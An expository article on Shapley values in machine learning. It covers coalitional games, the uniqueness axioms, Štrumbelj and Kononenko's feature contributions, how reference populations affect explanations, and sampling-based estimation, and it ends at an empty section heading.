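# Shapley values for explaining individual predictions, and how they differ from global importance

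## How the Shapley value shares a total among contributors

A prediction model is a function that turns known facts about a case, called features, into an output. For a loan applicant, the features might include income and age, and the output might be the probability of default. A local question about the model concerns one prediction, such as how far one applicant's income moved that applicant's predicted probability of default. A global question concerns a whole population or data set, such as how much income matters across all applicants.

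Many current answers to both questions are based on the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, long before anyone applied it to prediction models. The rule is easiest to follow in an example with people and money.

### Games, coalitions and increments

A coalitional game consists of a set of players, $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$, and a value function $v$ that gives a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the players. Each subset is a coalition, and $N$ is the grand coalition. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, took $v(S)$ to be the amount that the members of $S$ can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. The problem is to divide $v(N)$, the amount all the players win together, among them.

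By convention the empty coalition is worth nothing, $v(\emptyset) = 0$. The convention costs nothing either: if $v(\emptyset)$ is some other number, one can subtract it from the value of every coalition, and, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes, no difference between two coalitions changes. Those differences are all that the Shapley value uses. When player $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the increment is

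$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

A small example comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, a widely used method for explaining predictions with Shapley values. They put it to 52 people in a user study. Three men, here A, B and C, answer a set of questions, and together they earn one dollar for each question that the best of them got right. A got 5 right, B got 4 and C got none, so the group earns 5 dollars. The value of any coalition is the best score in it:

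- $v(\{A\}) = 5$, $v(\{B\}) = 4$, $v(\{C\}) = 0$
- $v(\{A,B\}) = 5$, $v(\{A,C\}) = 5$, $v(\{B,C\}) = 4$
- $v(\{A,B,C\}) = 5$

If each man takes what he could have earned alone, A claims 5 dollars, B claims 4 and C claims nothing, which adds up to 9 dollars when there are only 5 to share. If each instead takes what the group would lose by his leaving, A gets 1 dollar, because the group would still earn 4 without him. B and C get nothing, because the group would lose nothing without either one, and 4 dollars are left over. Both rules fail because the amount B adds depends on who is already there. He adds 4 dollars if A is absent and nothing if A is present, and there is no reason in the story to prefer one figure over the other.

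### Averaging over the orders of arrival

Shapley's rule uses both. Let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, with all $n!$ orders equally likely, and credit each player with the increment at the moment of arrival. The Shapley value of a player is the average of that credit:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{O} \Big[ v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O) \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)) \Big],$$

where the sum runs over all orders $O$, and $\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $O$. With three men there are six orders.

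| Order of arrival | A's increment | B's increment | C's increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the third row, B arrives first and raises the earnings from 0 to 4, A raises them from 4 to 5, and C changes nothing. Every row adds up to 5 because the increments in any order take the total from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(N)$, so the averages also add up to 5. With shares of 3, 2 and 0, A and B split the first four dollars equally because either could have earned them, and A gets the fifth because only A could have earned it.

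In larger games, one can often find the shares without listing every order. Shapley worked out the case of a landlord who owns a cornfield and $n-1$ peasants who own only their labour, where $f(l)$ is the value of the crop that $l$ peasants can raise on the land. The peasants produce nothing without the land, so a landlord who arrives in position $k$, after $k-1$ peasants, adds $f(k-1)$. Each position is equally likely, so the landlord's share is the average of $f(0), f(1), \dots, f(n-1)$, and the peasants divide the rest equally. Suppose there are two peasants, and one can raise a crop worth 6 while both together can raise a crop worth 9. The landlord then gets $(0+6+9)/3 = 5$, and each peasant gets 2.

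### The same value as a weighted sum over coalitions

The orderings formula repeats itself. In the table, the orders B, C, A and C, B, A give A the same increment, since A meets the same two men on arrival and it does not matter which of them came first. It is enough to take each coalition $S$ that lacks player $i$ and count the orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ different sequences, where $|S|$ is their number. The players who come after $i$ number $n - |S| - 1$ and can arrive in $(n-|S|-1)!$ sequences. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the $n!$ possible orders gives the weight of each increment:

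$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \Big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \Big].$$

For three players, the weight is $1/3$ when $S$ is empty, $1/6$ when it contains one other player, and $1/3$ when it contains both. A's share is therefore $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 5 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 5 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 = 3$, as before.

The factorials hide a simple pattern, which is easier to see in the form that Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, use:

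$$\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}.$$

The factor $1/n$ reflects that a player, such as the landlord, is equally likely to arrive in any position, and so to find any number of the other players already there, from none to all. The binomial coefficient counts the coalitions of a given size that could precede the player, and these share that size's $1/n$ equally. Coalitions of different sizes can therefore have very different weights. With ten players, the empty coalition has a weight of $1/10$, while each of the 126 possible coalitions of four other players has a weight of $1/1260$.

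The subset formula also reduces the arithmetic, but not enough for large games. Ten players can arrive in 3,628,800 orders but form only 1,024 coalitions. Thirty players can form more than one billion coalitions, and an exact calculation needs the value of every one unless the game has some special structure.

### The four axioms and Shapley's theorem

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of requirements. This is a stronger argument for it than averaging over random arrivals, which is only one possible way to divide the total. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010), which applies the value to the predictions of classifiers, lists four axioms for a rule $\phi$ that assigns payments to the players of any game.

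**Efficiency.** The payments add up to the whole amount:
$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N).$$
If $v(\emptyset)$ is not zero, they add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ instead.

**Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same payment:
$$v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\}) \text{ for all } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\} \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v).$$

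**Dummy.** A player who never adds anything receives nothing:
$$v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S) \text{ for all } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\} \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i(v) = 0.$$

**Additivity.** If the same players take part in two games, their payments for the combined game are the sums of their payments for each:
$$\phi(v + w) = \phi(v) + \phi(w), \quad \text{where } (v+w)(S) = v(S) + w(S).$$

Shapley proved in 1953 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. He listed three, which the article *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. His version of efficiency already implied the dummy axiom, and later writers split it into two axioms.

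Each of the four conditions is needed, because some sharing rule violates it but satisfies the other three. In the example of the three men, these rules produce quite different shares.

| Rule | A | B | C | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay each man what he would earn alone | 5 | 4 | 0 | Efficiency |
| Use only the order A, B, C | 5 | 0 | 0 | Symmetry |
| Divide the total equally | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | Dummy |
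| Divide the total equally among all who ever add something | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 | Additivity |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 0 | None |

The proof of uniqueness starts with a simple game for each non-empty coalition $R$, worth 1 if every member of $R$ is present and 0 otherwise. The players outside $R$ are dummies, so they get nothing. The members of $R$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets $1/|R|$. The same three axioms (dummy, symmetry and efficiency) also fix the shares in any multiple of this game. Shapley observed that every coalitional game is a sum of multiples of such games, so additivity fixes the shares in every game.

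For the three men, the sum has three terms: 5 times the game that needs only A, plus 4 times the game that needs only B, minus 4 times the game that needs both. The first two terms double-count the 4 dollars that A and B could each have earned alone, and the third term corrects for this. A and B split the correction equally, at 2 dollars each, which leaves A with $5 - 2 = 3$ and B with $4 - 2 = 2$.

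Additivity is needed to determine how A and B split the money in this example, though of the four axioms it has the weakest claim to be a principle of fairness. The other three axioms give C nothing and leave 5 dollars for A and B. Because A and B contribute differently, symmetry doesn't apply to them, and without additivity any split of the 5 dollars would be allowed.

### Young's route through monotonicity

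The economist H. Peyton Young found a way to do without additivity. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced both it and the dummy axiom with a condition that he called strong monotonicity. Compare two games $v$ and $w$ with the same players. If player $i$'s increment to every coalition is at least as large in $v$ as in $w$, then $i$'s payment must be at least as large in $v$:

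$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \ge w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S) \text{ for all } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\} \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i(v) \ge \phi_i(w).$$

The Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient rule that meets this condition. Young proved this in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), and Lundberg and Lee based the uniqueness theorem for SHAP on his result.

The condition implies that a player whose increments are identical in two games must receive the same payment in both, because the inequality then holds in both directions. A payment may therefore depend only on the player's own increments. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, used this in a compact proof that moves from the game in question to games with more and more interchangeable players, keeping one player's increments fixed at each step.

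In the example of the three men, C's increments are all zero, as they would be in a game where no coalition earns anything. Symmetry and efficiency give everyone nothing in that game, so C gets nothing here too. If A's score is lowered from 5 to 4, B still adds 4 dollars when A is absent and zero when A is present, so B's payment cannot change. A and B are now interchangeable and C still adds nothing, so A and B must split 4 dollars equally. B therefore gets 2 dollars in both the altered game and the original, and efficiency leaves 3 dollars for A in the original.

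The appeal of Young's theorem is that it requires a player's share to depend only on that player's own increments, a condition he judged "only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom itself". Someone who doubts that shares should add up across unrelated games may still accept that no player's share should fall when their contributions rise.

### Choosing the game

Both theorems concern a rule that covers many games, since additivity and monotonicity restrict how payments in different games relate to each other. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, narrowed the range of games required. The payments in a given game $v$ are fixed if the axioms hold for the games that $v$ induces within each coalition and for sums and differences of these. The proof still takes $v$ as given, and the axioms do not determine what $v$ should be.

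The choice can change the shares. For example, the same three men with the same scores could play for a prize that pays 5 dollars if anyone gets five questions right and nothing otherwise. B would then be a dummy, and the Shapley value would give A the whole 5 dollars. The grand coalition would still earn 5 dollars, and only the values of coalitions without A, which never formed, would change.

In economics, Shapley warned that a single number per coalition does not always describe a game adequately. Prediction models present a more basic difficulty, because someone must first define those numbers. The features are the players, and Merrick and Taly (2019) call setting up the game the key step in applying the method. If the total is a single prediction, the shares give a local explanation. Covert and colleagues instead divide a model's predictive power over a whole population, which gives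 a measure of global importance. Even for a single prediction, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) points out that there are several ways to define the game, and they lead to different Shapley values. A model gives an output when every feature has a value, but its output when only some values are known is usually undefined. Someone has to choose a definition before Shapley's theorem can apply.

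## Explaining one prediction against the average prediction

The definition is easiest to choose for a linear model, whose output is a constant plus one term per feature:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n.$$

Someone who does not know the value of feature $i$ can replace the term $\beta_i x_i$ with its average over some population, $\beta_i E[X_i]$. Learning the value then moves the prediction by

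$$\phi_i(x) = \beta_i \,(x_i - E[X_i]).$$

Štrumbelj and Kononenko set out to extend this formula to all kinds of models in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2013; in print 2014). They call the quantity situational importance and credit it to the political scientist Christopher Achen, who published a book on interpreting regression in 1982. The statistician Ulrike Grömping cites the same book for level importance, the coefficient times the feature's mean. Unlike level importance, which describes a whole population, situational importance depends on the feature's value in one instance.

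Their example is the model $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$, where both features are uniform between $-1$ and 1 and so have a mean of zero. For the instance $(\tfrac12, \tfrac13)$, the value of $x_1$ contributes $2 \cdot \tfrac12 = 1$ and the value of $x_2$ contributes $-3 \cdot \tfrac13 = -1$. The prediction is $4 + 1 - 1 = 4$.

That is also the model's average output when no feature value is known, which is called the null prediction and written $\phi_0$. A null model returns $\phi_0$ for every input. On this instance, both feature values affect the linear model's prediction, but their effects cancel, so the prediction equals $\phi_0$.

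Both features vary over the same range, so $x_2$, which has the larger coefficient, has greater global importance across the population. In this instance, however, the two contributions are equal in size, and at $(\tfrac12, 0)$ the value of $x_2$ would contribute nothing because it is exactly average. A contribution of zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

### Changing one feature at a time

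In a linear model, a feature value contributes the same amount whatever the other values are. This is also true of any additive model, meaning one whose output is a sum of separate feature effects. It isn't true when features interact, as they do in most models that need explaining.

Two methods from 2008, one by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and the other by Vincent Lemaire and colleagues, could explain any model by averaging over one feature while keeping the rest fixed:

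$$\phi_i(x) = f(x) - E[f(x_1, \dots, X_i, \dots, x_n)].$$

For an additive model, this method gives the same contributions as before. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed in 2010 that it fails for the logical expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1 because at least one of its two values is 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the result certain to be 1, so the method gives both values a contribution of zero, even though together they produce the result.

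For "1 OR 1", if both values are hidden, and 0 and 1 are equally likely for each, the result is 1 with probability $3/4$. Knowing the two values raises this probability to 1, but the method assigns none of the increase to either value. For "1 AND 1", the method assigns too much. Hiding either value lowers the expected result from 1 to $1/2$, so each value gets $1/2$, for a total of 1. The null prediction is $1/4$, so there is only $3/4$ to share.

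Averaging over one feature at a time follows the same rule as in the earlier game, when each of the three men took what the group would lose if he left. It measures only what a player adds to the coalition of all the other players.

### From the prediction difference to the contributions

Štrumbelj and Kononenko solve this by hiding every possible set of features. For a classifier, the user first picks a class to explain, usually the predicted one, and $f(x)$ is the model's output for that class. If there are two classes and the outputs are probabilities, picking the other class reverses the sign of every contribution.

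Let $A$ be the set of all possible inputs, which the 2010 definition assumes to be finite. The null prediction is the average output over all of them:

$$\phi_0 = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{y \in A} f(y).$$

For a coalition $S$ of known features, take any input $y$ and overwrite its values for the features in $S$ with those of the explained instance $x$. Call the resulting mixed input $\tau(x, y, S)$. The prediction difference is the average output over these mixed inputs, minus the null prediction:

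$$\Delta(S) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{y \in A} f(\tau(x, y, S)) - \phi_0.$$

This is the value function of the game. The empty coalition has $\Delta(\emptyset) = 0$, and the grand coalition has $\Delta(N) = f(x) - \phi_0$, which is the total to be shared.

The next step splits each $\Delta(S)$ into interactions, one for every subset of $S$:

$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{W \subseteq S} I(W), \qquad I(\emptyset) = 0.$$

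There is only one way to do this. For a single feature, $I(\{i\})$ must equal $\Delta(\{i\})$. For a pair, $I(\{i,j\})$ is whatever remains of $\Delta(\{i,j\})$ after subtracting the two single terms, and larger sets follow in the same way:

$$I(S) = \Delta(S) - \sum_{W \subsetneq S} I(W).$$

An interaction would not exist if any of its members were missing, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko hold the members equally responsible for it and divide it equally among them. A feature's contribution is the sum of its shares:

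$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{W \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{I(W \cup \{i\})}{|W| + 1}.$$

These contributions are the Shapley values of the game $\Delta$. The likely reason comes from Shapley's uniqueness proof, which writes a game as a weighted sum of simple games. $I(W)$ is the weight on the simple game whose value is 1 when every member of $W$ is present and 0 otherwise, and the axioms split that game's value equally among the members of $W$.

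Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove the result by counting instead. They write each interaction as a sum of prediction differences with alternating signs and work out the total weight that each difference receives in $\phi_i$. If $k = n - |S| - 1$ features lie outside $S \cup \{i\}$, the weight of $\Delta(S \cup \{i\})$ is

$$\sum_{a=0}^{k} \frac{(-1)^a \binom{k}{a}}{|S| + 1 + a} = \int_0^1 t^{|S|} (1-t)^k \, dt = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}.$$

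Here $a$ is the number of extra members in a larger interaction in which the difference appears. The term $\Delta(S)$ gets the same weight with a minus sign, and together they give the subset formula for the Shapley value.

For "1 OR 1", the steps are short:

1. The null prediction is $3/4$, since three of the four possible inputs give 1.
2. Knowing either value, or both, makes the result certain, so $\Delta(\{1\}) = \Delta(\{2\}) = \Delta(\{1,2\}) = 1/4$.
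3. The single terms are $I(\{1\}) = I(\{2\}) = 1/4$, and the interaction of the pair is $I(\{1,2\}) = 1/4 - 1/4 - 1/4 = -1/4$.
4. Each value gets its own $1/4$ and half of the interaction, so $\phi_1 = \phi_2 = 1/4 - 1/8 = 1/8$.

The interaction is negative because once one of the two values is known, the other adds nothing. The contributions sum to $1/4$, as required, which is the difference between this prediction of 1 and the average prediction of $3/4$.

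Changing the second value to 0 makes the expression "1 OR 0". The result is still 1, but $\Delta(\{2\})$ is now $1/2 - 3/4 = -1/4$, and the interaction becomes $+1/4$. The first value contributes $3/8$, three times as much as before, because the result now depends on it alone. The second contributes $-1/8$. In a model with interactions, a feature value's contribution in one instance therefore cannot be carried over to another instance with the same value.

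Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the contributions by sampling, because a model with many features has too many coalitions for an exact calculation and because each prediction difference here is itself an average over many inputs.

### What the axioms mean for a prediction

Efficiency now reads

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i(x).$$

The contributions are in the units of the model's output, and they sum to the difference between the actual prediction and the null prediction. They are therefore comparable across instances and models, although two models may have different null predictions.

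The dummy axiom assigns a feature value a contribution of zero if knowing it never changes the expected output, whatever else is known. Under the 2010 definition, a feature that does not appear in the model's formula meets this condition because overwriting its value does not change the output. A feature that does appear in the formula can also meet it, as $x_2$ does in the linear model when it takes its average value. Even when the condition is not met, a contribution can be zero because positive increments to some coalitions cancel negative increments to others.

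Symmetry likewise concerns the model's expected outputs, not its formula, so two features that play the same role in the formula can still receive different contributions if one's value is more common than the other's.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko pay less attention to additivity, but it has a practical use. If a model's output is the average of a hundred decision trees, each feature's contribution for the whole model is the average of its contributions for the individual trees, provided all the trees use the same reference inputs.

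### Three definitions of an unknown value

The axioms would also hold for other versions of $\Delta$, and Štrumbelj and his colleagues have used three. In *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (2009) removed features by retraining. They used $\Delta(S) = f^*(S) - f^*(\emptyset)$, where $f^*(S)$ is the prediction for $x$ from a classifier trained only on the features in $S$.

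Retraining avoids inventing values for the missing features. But it requires the original training data and the learning algorithm, and an exact explanation needs a classifier for every subset of features. It also changes what the contributions describe. Suppose a data set contains a feature and an exact copy of it, and the model uses only the original. A classifier trained on either one alone would do equally well, so retraining gives both the same contribution, even though changing the copy could never alter the model's output.

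The 2010 definition keeps the model as it is and averages over all possible inputs, with every value of a feature equally likely. Štrumbelj and Kononenko chose this because they were equally interested in every feature value. The resulting average can be far from that of any real population. In one of their examples, a model predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, and half of the reference passengers are women, although men far outnumbered women on board. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, and it lists the 2009 and 2010 versions separately because they do this differently.

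The third version allows some values to be more common than others. After Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2011), in *A General Method for Visualizing and Explaining Black-Box Regression Models*, had extended the approach from classes to numerical outputs, the 2014 paper defined the prediction for a coalition as

$$f_S(x) = E[f \mid X_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S],$$

which is the expected output over instances that share the known values. To compute it, they assume that the features are independent. Known values then carry no information about unknown ones, and the prediction difference becomes

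$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{y} p(y)\,\big[f(\tau(x,y,S)) - f(y)\big],$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of input $y$. If all inputs are equally likely, this is the 2010 definition again.

*Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions* (Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues, 2013) states that its approximation depends on features being independent. Many real features, such as age and income, are not, and for them the formula used to compute the conditional expectation can give a different number from the expectation itself.

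### Changing the reference population

A contribution always answers a question of the form "Why $f(x)$ rather than $E(f(x))$?", as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) phrases it. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, but the same paper points out that there may be no possible input whose output is the null prediction, $E(f(x))$. For "1 OR 1", the null prediction is $3/4$, but the expression can only equal 0 or 1.

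*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows that a contribution measured against the average prediction is the mean of the contributions found by comparing $x$ with one reference input at a time. For "1 OR 1" there are four reference inputs. Three of them give the result 1, and comparing with any of these gives each value a contribution of zero. Comparing with "0 OR 0" gives each value $1/2$. The mean of $0$, $0$, $0$ and $1/2$ is the contribution of $1/8$ found above.

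The contributions therefore depend on how common "0 OR 0" is in the reference population. If the two values are independent and each is 1 with probability $q$, the null prediction is $1 - (1-q)^2$, and each value contributes $(1-q)^2/2$.

| Probability $q$ of a 1 | Null prediction | Contribution of each value | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.405 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 1 |

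The model, the instance and the prediction are the same in every row, but the contribution in the top row is 81 times that in the bottom row. In the linear model, changing the mean of one feature changes only that feature's contribution. For example, if the mean of $x_1$ rises from 0 to $1/2$, the null prediction rises from 4 to 5 and the contribution of $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0, while $x_2$ still contributes $-1$.

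A different population can also change which feature seems to matter most. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal company whose applicants are 90% men. Half of the applicants are good lifters, all of them men. One model recommends only men who are good lifters, and the prediction being explained is for such a man. With the applicants as the reference population, the null prediction is 0.5, being male contributes 0.05 and being a good lifter contributes 0.45. If all four combinations of the two features are equally likely, the null prediction is 0.25 and each feature contributes 0.375. The model uses both features in the same way, so their contributions differ in the first case only because good lifters are rarer than men among the applicants.

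This matters to anyone who uses contributions to look for discrimination. Merrick and Taly's other model recommends every man and no woman. For the same applicant, being male contributes 0.50 if the comparison group has equal numbers of men and women, but only 0.10 if it consists of the actual applicants, because nearly all of them are men and so are also recommended. The 0.10 correctly explains why his score is above average, but it is a poor guide to how the model treats women.

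Merrick and Taly found it somewhat unclear whether Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method calls for sampling feature values uniformly or from the distribution of actual inputs. SHAP users still make this choice when they supply a sample of reference inputs, known as background data. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), repeated runs with different background data can produce different explanations of the same prediction by the same model.

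*RelShap* (2026) treats the choice between the training data and the full data set as background data as minor, on the grounds that it makes a negligible difference when the two have similar distributions. But manipulated or heavily skewed background data can distort the explanation substantially. Both points fit the arithmetic above, where the contributions depend on the distribution of the reference inputs rather than the particular sample used to represent it.

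### What the model has learned

The method does not use the correct answer for the instance it explains. Štrumbelj and Kononenko write that it explains "what the model has learned, regardless of whether the knowledge is correct". They tested this on artificial data sets for which they knew the true rule.

One of these, Monks1, has six features, and an instance belongs to class 1 if the first two features are equal or the fifth equals 1. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class, cannot learn that equality between two features matters. In the 2010 paper, naive Bayes misclassifies an instance whose fifth feature is 2, while a model built from boosted decision trees learns the rule. In the explanations for both models, the value 2 counts against class 1.

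The 2014 paper uses an instance that meets both conditions. Naive Bayes now predicts the correct class using only the fifth feature, and its explanation gives the first two features zero. A neural network makes a similar prediction, but its explanation credits all three features. Changing one feature at a time would have given every feature zero for the network, because either condition is enough on its own.

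The table shows an idealised calculation that compares a naive Bayes model fitted to all 432 possible inputs with a model that follows the true rule. The inputs are equally likely. The first two features have three possible values each, and the fifth has four. Both models have a null prediction of 0.5, and in each of the two instances the first two features are equal.

| | Naive Bayes, fifth feature = 2 | True rule, fifth feature = 2 | Naive Bayes, fifth feature = 1 | True rule, fifth feature = 1 |
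|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 0 | 0.306 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Second feature | 0 | 0.306 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Fifth feature | −0.167 | −0.111 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Prediction for class 1 | 0.333 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictions in the last two columns are identical, and only the contributions show that naive Bayes has missed half of the rule. But a reader has to know the rule already to recognise this as a mistake. On a data set whose features had no relation to the class, a support vector machine (another type of classifier) found patterns in the noise, and its explanation showed substantial contributions from irrelevant features.

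Two accurate models can also have different explanations for the same instance. In another artificial data set, an instance belongs to class 1 if $A_1 > 0.5$, $A_2 > 0.7$ or $A_3 < 0.4$, and two more features, $A_4$ and $A_5$, are copies of $A_1$ and $A_2$. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained an instance with $A_1 = 0.96$, $A_2 = 0.72$ and $A_3 = 0.67$, which meets the conditions on $A_1$ and $A_2$ but not the one on $A_3$. A neural network and a collection of decision trees were equally good at predicting the class. The trees used only one feature from each pair, and the contributions went to those features. The network used both features from each pair, and its explanation divided the credit among all four.

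The copies also show a drawback of assuming independence. Suppose the values are uniform between 0 and 1, and compare a model that checks only $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ with one that also applies the same thresholds to the copies. The two models make the same prediction for every instance that can occur in the data. But when the features vary independently, the reference inputs include cases where a copy differs from its original and the models disagree. The null prediction is 0.79 for the three-check model and about 0.93 for the five-check model. For the instance above, the contribution of $A_1$ is about 0.13 in the three-check model and 0.02 in the five-check model.

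## Estimating the contributions by sampling orderings

An exact calculation is feasible only for small models, because the number of coalitions and the number of inputs to average over for each coalition both grow exponentially with the number of features. Twenty features with four possible values each form about a million coalitions and about a trillion possible inputs.

Avoiding only one of these computations is not enough. The 2009 retraining version did not average over inputs, but it still needed a classifier for every coalition. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, estimated the Shapley value of any game from a random sample of orderings. This avoids going through all the coalitions, but it helps only if the value of a single coalition is quick to compute, which is not the case here.

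### Drawing an ordering and an input together

Štrumbelj and Kononenko removed both costs in 2010 by merging the two averages into one. When the definition of $\Delta$ goes into the orderings formula, the null prediction cancels, which leaves

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{n!\,|A|} \sum_{O} \sum_{y \in A} \Big[ f(\tau(x, y, \mathrm{Pre}_i(O) \cup \{i\})) - f(\tau(x, y, \mathrm{Pre}_i(O))) \Big].$$

This is a plain average over all pairs of an ordering $O$ and an input $y$, so the average over a random sample of pairs is an estimate of it. For feature $i$, the algorithm runs as follows:

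1. Choose the number of samples $m$ and start with a total of zero.
2. Draw a random ordering $O$ of the features and a random input $y$.
3. Build a mixed input that takes the values of feature $i$ and of all features before it in $O$ from the explained instance $x$, and all other values from $y$.
4. Build another mixed input that is identical except that feature $i$ also takes its value from $y$.
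5. Subtract the model's output in step 4 from its output in step 3, and add the difference to the total.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are $m$ differences, then divide the total by $m$.

Suppose a model predicts default from a loan applicant's income, age, debt and years of employment, and the ordering is debt, income, age, employment. To sample the contribution of income, the algorithm combines the applicant's debt and income with the age and years of employment of a randomly drawn person. It then replaces the applicant's income with that person's. The two inputs differ only in income, so the first output minus the second is the sampled contribution of income for this ordering and this person.

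Each sample requires two predictions, however many features there are. The method also works for continuous features, where listing all the inputs is impossible. For the 2014 definition, step 2 draws $y$ with probability $p(y)$ instead of giving every input the same chance.

### How many samples are enough

Every pair in the double sum has the same chance of selection, so the expected value of one sample is exactly $\phi_i(x)$, and the estimate is unbiased. If a single sample has variance $\sigma_i^2$, the mean of $m$ independent samples has variance $\sigma_i^2/m$. For large $m$ the mean is approximately normal, and its error stays below $Z\sigma_i/\sqrt{m}$ with a probability that depends on $Z$. For a probability of 99%, $Z$ is 2.576. Setting this margin equal to the tolerated error $e$ and solving for $m$ gives

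$$m = \frac{Z^2 \sigma_i^2}{e^2}.$$

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The number of features affects the error only through the variance.

If the model's output is a probability, every sample lies between $-1$ and 1. The variance of the samples is then at most 1, reached only when half of them are $-1$ and half are 1. In this worst case, keeping the error below 0.01 with 99% probability requires $2.576^2/0.01^2$, or about 66,000 samples. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give about 65,000 samples per feature.

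The expression "1 OR 1" needs far fewer samples. For the contribution of its first value, the sample is 0 if the second feature comes first in the ordering, because both mixed inputs then contain the second 1 and both outputs are 1. If the first feature comes first, the sample is 1 when $y$ is "0 OR 0" and 0 otherwise. The probability of a 1 is therefore $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac18$, which is also the exact contribution. The variance is $\tfrac18 \cdot \tfrac78 = \tfrac{7}{64}$, so about 7,300 samples suffice for the same precision. Sampling is wasteful here because there are only eight pairs of an ordering and an input, but 7,300 samples would also be enough for a feature with the same variance in a model with a thousand features.

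An error of 0.01 is still 8% of a contribution of $1/8$. In their 2014 timing tests, Štrumbelj and Kononenko required a relative error of at most 1% with 95% probability, which in this example would take about 269,000 samples. Showing that a contribution is small takes far fewer samples than estimating it with a small relative error.

These figures rely on the normal approximation. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, describes later error bounds that don't require it when the variance or range of the increments is known. For increments between $-1$ and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error below 0.01 with 99% probability after about 106,000 samples.

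### The experiments of 2010

Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested the method on 23 data sets with eight kinds of classifier, including naive Bayes, random forests and neural networks. Eight of the data sets were artificial and had at most eight features, so exact contributions were available for comparison. About 1,000 samples per feature gave a reasonably low error. With more than 10,000, every estimated contribution in every test instance was very close to its exact value.

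The highest variance recorded for any feature was 0.44, in a data set where the class is the colour of a point on a chessboard. For that feature, the 99% margin of error is 0.054 with 1,000 samples and 0.017 with 10,000. Models that had learned little were the easiest to explain, because their outputs hardly changed from one mixed input to another.

Another experiment measured the variances on all 23 data sets, using 50,000 samples per feature, and used them to calculate the time needed for an error of 0.01. On an ordinary laptop, most explanations took less than a minute. But on Arrhythmia, a medical data set with 279 features, explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes model took more than an hour.

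Slow predictions are a more likely cause of the problem on Arrhythmia than variance, since boosted naive Bayes was also slow on some smaller data sets. The variance on Arrhythmia averaged about 0.001 per feature for the model that was hardest to explain. If each feature received only the samples it needed, the whole explanation would take about 19,000 samples, compared with about 107,000 for Monks2, which has six features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that the method is less suitable for models with several hundred features, and added that an explanation with a hundred or more numbers is hard to understand anyway.

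### Giving more samples to the features that need them

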